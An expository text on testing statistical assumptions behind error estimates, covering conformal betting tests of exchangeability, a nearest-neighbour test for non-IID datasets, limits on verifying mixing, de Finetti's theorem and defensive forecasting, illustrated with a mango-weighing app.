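As in conformal prediction, let the score of each mango be the size of the app's error in predicting its weight. When the $n$-th mango arrives, let $L_n$ be the number of earlier mangoes with larger errors. If there are no ties, the p-value of the new mango is

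$$p_n=\frac{L_n+\tau_n}{n},$$

where $\tau_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A small p-value means that the new error is unusually large. If the mangoes are exchangeable, $p_n$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, by the same rank argument as in conformal prediction. The p-values are also independent of one another.

Before each mango, the player chooses a betting function $f_n$ that is never negative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The capital is then multiplied by $f_n(p_n)$. A simple choice is $f(p)=1.5-p$, which wins when p-values are small. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, uses a family of linear bets that includes this one. Here is a short run in which the app's errors grow:

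| Mango | Error, grams | Larger earlier errors | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 31 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 38 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| 6 | 44 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.96 |

If every later error is again the largest so far, the capital passes 20 by the twelfth mango. Under exchangeability, the capital has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$ (Ville's inequality). Otherwise the player could stop on reaching $c$ and have an expected capital above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts.

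Betting on the observations themselves can't work. Suppose the data are coin flips, and a bet multiplies the player's capital by $a$ after heads and by $b$ after tails. The bet mustn't gain on average for any coin, including one that always lands heads, so $a$ can be at most 1. Likewise, a coin that always lands tails limits $b$ to at most 1, so the player's capital can never grow. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The conformal player avoids this problem by seeing only the p-values, which have the same distribution for every exchangeable process.

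Vovk ran such a test on 9,298 handwritten digits collected by the US Postal Service, the kind of data that Harman and Kulkarni gave as an example. The capital grew from 1 to $4.71\times10^{18}$, but after a random shuffle of the same digits, it ended at 0.0142. The digits in their original order clearly fail the assumption, though the effect on a classifier's accuracy need not be equally large.

Hallberg Szabadváry measured how quickly an alarm comes after conditions change. When a model trained to predict the quality of white wines was given red wines instead, its typical error rose from 0.49 to 0.81 quality points. With an alarm threshold of 100, linear bets detected the change after a median of 86 red wines. *WATCH*, a 2025 paper, adapts this kind of betting to monitor deployed AI systems.

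Betting lets the player detect a change, but it slowly loses money while the data are exchangeable. With the bet $1.5-p$, the capital typically shrinks by about 4% per mango and is down to about 0.01 after 100, so a later change takes longer to detect. One remedy is to divide the money among several players, one of whom never bets. In Hallberg Szabadváry's version with five players, the total can't fall below 0.2.

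The test also detects only what its scores and bets respond to. If every mango gets the same score, the p-values are random numbers and the player learns nothing. Linear bets fail when the p-values move towards both ends of the interval but still average one half, so Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved bets that respond to changes in spread. An analyst who tries many scores and bets loses the 5% guarantee by reporting only the richest player, but keeps it by averaging the players' capital.

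### Do neighbouring images sit close together in the dataset?

*Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023) presents a way to test a finished dataset for a common problem, that items collected close together tend to be alike. The method uses a trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, finds the ten images most similar to it, and measures how far each one is from the original image in the dataset's order. If the order doesn't matter, these distances should follow the same distribution as those between random pairs.

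For example, two random images from a set of 2,500 have a 7.8% chance of being within 100 places of each other. If the set contains a run of 250 consecutive airplane pictures, the chance for two random pictures from that run is 64%. Short distances will therefore be too common if many of an airplane's nearest neighbours come from the same run.

The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of distances. To see how large a gap chance would produce, the program shuffles the dataset 25 times and recomputes the statistic each time. Since 25 shuffles alone can't give a p-value below 1/26, the program fits a smooth curve to the results. Very small p-values are therefore extrapolations.

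Cummings and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 images, with 50 runs for each arrangement. The test gave low p-values in almost every run when the images were sorted by category, when the mix of categories drifted, and when 250 consecutive airplanes sat in the middle of 2,500 images. The p-values were spread evenly, as they should be, when the images were drawn at random. The method can also score each image separately, which helps an analyst find the unusual stretch. But it uses only the images, so it would not detect a change in labelling rules halfway through.

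### What no test can detect

Shuffling a dataset removes everything these tests can detect, but it doesn't fix the underlying problem. After a shuffle, the 10,000 frames of 20 mangoes would usually pass both tests, though they still show only 20 mangoes. According to Shafer, researchers routinely shuffle standard datasets before applying methods that assume exchangeability, because the data in their original order generally fail the tests. Cummings and colleagues warn that a shuffled dataset may still not represent future data.

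Some departures from exchangeability leave too little evidence to detect, even when the data are in their original order. In an example from Ramdas and colleagues, the first flip uses one coin and all later flips use another. The sequence isn't exchangeable, but you can't tell from one flip that its coin was different. No test can detect every departure, so researchers have to choose which ones to look for. One test by Ramdas and colleagues compares how well Markov chains fit a sequence of flips with how well the best single coin does. For the town whose weather repeats with probability 0.9, the evidence against exchangeability would eventually grow by about 45% a day.

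Some departures from i.i.d. sampling can't be detected, however long the sequence. Suppose one coin has a 90% chance of heads and another has a 10% chance, and someone picks one at random and flips it forever. The flips are exchangeable but not i.i.d. If a test falsely rejects i.i.d. data at most 5% of the time, whatever the coin, it also rejects this sequence at most 5% of the time, because its rejection rate here is the average of its rates for the two coins. For the same reason, someone who has seen only copies of one photograph can't rule out that they were drawn independently from a source containing only that photograph.

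Comparing an old record with a new one doesn't always help either. Ryabko (2008) proved in *An impossibility result for process discrimination* that no procedure can always tell whether two independent binary sequences come from the same process, even if both processes are stationary and have stable long-run averages. Every procedure makes errors at a substantial rate for some of these processes.

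Failing to reject an assumption is weak evidence against small departures from it. Suppose an app's error rate rises from 10% to 12% halfway through 1,000 test mangoes. An ordinary comparison of the two halves at the 5% level would miss the change about 83% of the time. A developer who relies on a passed test should work out how large a change the test would probably have detected, and add that much to the margin of error. The result still applies only to the period of the test.

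### Why one path cannot verify mixing

For a single sequence, mixing is harder to check than exchangeability because mixing concerns the distant future. For example, an app's errors might come from either of two processes. In the first, the error rate is set randomly to 5% or 40% at the start and never changes. In the second, the rate starts the same way but switches to the other value with probability one in a billion at each step. In both, errors are independent while the rate stays the same.

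Only the second process mixes. But the probability that it switches at all in 10,000 observations is only about 0.00001, and if it doesn't switch, the two processes are indistinguishable. Any test on 10,000 observations will therefore indicate mixing with almost the same probability for both. A longer record doesn't solve the problem, since we can make the switches even rarer.

An analyst with a record from the 5% stretch would find almost no dependence and report an error rate of about 5% with a small margin of error, even though the second process has a long-run error rate of 22.5%.

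To use the bounds in *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2016), a forecaster has to know a beta coefficient or estimate it from the data. The paper cites an estimation method by the same authors, but adds that the method works only if the process is beta-mixing, "an assumption that cannot be verified".

Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, showed how to estimate mixing while assuming only that the sequence is stationary and ergodic, which implies that its long-run averages settle on the same values in every run. As a single record grows, their estimators converge to the sum of all the alpha or beta coefficients, or to infinity if that sum is infinite. The estimators divide the possible values into ever finer cells and compare the rate at which past and future patterns occur together to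 the rate expected under independence. Khaleghi and Lugosi also report that they could not verify some of the main claims in the earlier work on estimation by McDonald and colleagues.

Phi coefficients are harder to estimate because they depend on the worst possible past, which may be extremely rare. Yao (2026) solved this case in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended $\ell_1$-Sum of $\phi$-Mixing Coefficients* by ignoring pasts that have occurred too rarely and lowering the cut-off as the record grows.

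These results weaken the claim that we can estimate mixing only by assuming mixing, but they don't make mixing verifiable. Ergodicity rules out the process that never switches, but a single record can't confirm ergodicity. The results also hold only in the limit. For the process that switches once in a billion steps, the estimates could look reassuring for hundreds of millions of observations before they began to approach the truth. An infinite sum of mixing coefficients doesn't prove that mixing is absent, because a slowly mixing process can also have one.

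### Making the assumption true by drawing at random

The strongest justification for assuming independence is a physical random draw, because the person making the draw creates the randomness. An auditor who checks randomly chosen outputs doesn't need to know how the outputs depend on one another. Leibniz's objection that the future may differ from the past doesn't apply, since the auditor's conclusion is only about a list of outputs that already exists.

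Nobody can draw a random sample from next year's patients. Even when a random draw is possible, some of the chosen patients may refuse to take part, and those who remain may not be representative.

Shuffling a finite dataset makes it exchangeable but not i.i.d., as Hallberg Szabadváry points out. For example, a shuffled list of 500 good and 500 bad mangoes is certain to contain equal numbers of each, but any i.i.d. process would produce an exact tie with a probability of at most about 2.5%. Conformal prediction and tests of exchangeability remain valid on shuffled data because they don't require independence.

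### Judging that the order doesn't matter

If there has been no random draw, we may still judge that the order of the observations is irrelevant. De Finetti's theorem connects this judgement to i.i.d. sampling. For an infinite exchangeable sequence of 0-or-1 observations, there is a probability distribution $\mu$ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that every sequence of $n$ outcomes with $k$ ones has probability

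$$\Pr(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,\mu(d\theta).$$

The sequence therefore has the same distribution as independent flips of a coin whose bias $\theta$ was drawn at random. For the two coins with biases 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of two heads is $\frac12(0.81+0.01)=0.41$. Independent flips with the same overall chance of heads, 0.5, would give 0.25.

To see why the theorem is true, suppose that $K$ of the first $N$ observations are ones. By exchangeability, every order is equally likely, so the first $n$ observations are like $n$ cards dealt from a shuffled deck of $N$ cards, $K$ of them marked. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, dealing $n$ cards hardly changes the proportion of marked cards in the deck, so the deals are almost independent, and each card is marked with probability $K/N$. As $N$ grows, $K/N$ converges to $\theta$.

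This is a strong argument for treating data as i.i.d. with an unknown distribution, because someone who sees no reason to treat any observation differently from the others doesn't have to assume independence separately. The theorem extends to nearly all kinds of data that occur in practice.

The theorem needs an infinite sequence, though. If two cards are dealt from a deck of one red and one black card, their colors are exchangeable but never match, whereas two flips of any coin match at least half the time. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, finds that exchangeability and i.i.d. sampling hardly differ for infinite sequences, but says they may differ vastly for finite ones.

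A more serious objection is that a judgement of symmetry may reflect only ignorance. A buyer who knows nothing about a crate of mangoes may judge them exchangeable. If the seller then mentions that the top half came from another orchard, the judgement no longer holds, although the mangoes have not changed. The symmetry must also cover future observations as well as past ones.

### Relying on a mechanism or on past success

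Sometimes we know enough about how the data arise to derive the assumption. One roll of a die doesn't affect the next, and a queue starts afresh whenever it empties. McDonald and colleagues list several standard time-series models known to be beta-mixing, including models of economic growth and share-price volatility. Unlike a judgement of symmetry, a known mechanism can also support claims about conditions that haven't occurred yet.

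But the derivation is only as reliable as the model. For these series, the speed of mixing depends on the model's true parameters, which an analyst has to estimate. The bounds of McDonald and colleagues are attractive because they hold even if the forecasting model is wrong, but an analyst who derives mixing from that same model has to assume that it is right about the mixing.

Relying on a forecasting method's past success requires no theory, but the record supports next year's forecast only if next year resembles the past, and using the record to justify that assumption is circular, as Hume argued. Still, twenty years of success through changing conditions seems a better reason to trust a method than a plausible argument from symmetry. A long record also shows how fast conditions have changed so far, which is needed to apply bounds for drifting data. Even someone who accepts induction in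 general has to decide which feature of the past will persist. If labels have flipped every day, for example, they have to decide whether to expect the same label tomorrow or another flip.

Most error estimates rest on several of these grounds at once. A hospital may draw test patients at random from this year's records, then assume on the basis of past success that next year's patients will be similar. The random draw justifies the margin of error for this year's patients, but not the assumption that next year's will be similar. Quoting that margin for next year without stating the assumption is therefore misleading.

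### Doing without a background distribution

Another response is to seek guarantees that hold for any sequence, so that no such assumption is needed. In Shafer's view, good prediction depends more on whether the forecaster learns each answer before making the next forecast than on whether the examples come from a probability distribution.

Shafer's example is defensive forecasting, a method developed with Vovk and Akimichi Takemura. Each day a forecaster announces a probability $p$ of rain, and a gambler tries to get rich by betting at those odds. A statistical test of the forecasts amounts to a strategy for this gambler. Suppose the gambler's stake $s(p)$ changes continuously with the forecast. The gain is $s(p)(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the stake is zero for some forecast, the forecaster announces that one, and the gambler wins nothing. Otherwise, by continuity,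 the stake is always positive or always negative. The forecaster announces $p=1$ if it is positive and $p=0$ if it is negative, and the gambler can't gain whether or not it rains. The forecasts therefore pass the test on every sequence.

The usual reply is that such guarantees only bound performance relative to a set of other predictors. Regret, for instance, measures how much worse a learner does than the best fixed predictor in a class, so a learner with low regret may still be wrong half the time if every predictor in the class is. An i.i.d. test set, by contrast, gives an estimate of the error rate itself.

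This reply is right about regret, but some guarantees of this kind don't involve comparison with a rival. Defensive forecasts pass a chosen test, and adaptive conformal intervals reach 90% average coverage on any sequence. However, uninformative predictions can satisfy these guarantees. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day will pass a test of overall frequency but won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

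The guarantees also depend on regular feedback. Shafer accepts that a juror, who has to decide a single case, is in a different position. The two sides in a trial will propose different sets of earlier cases for comparison, and Shafer thinks machine learning can't help in choosing between them.
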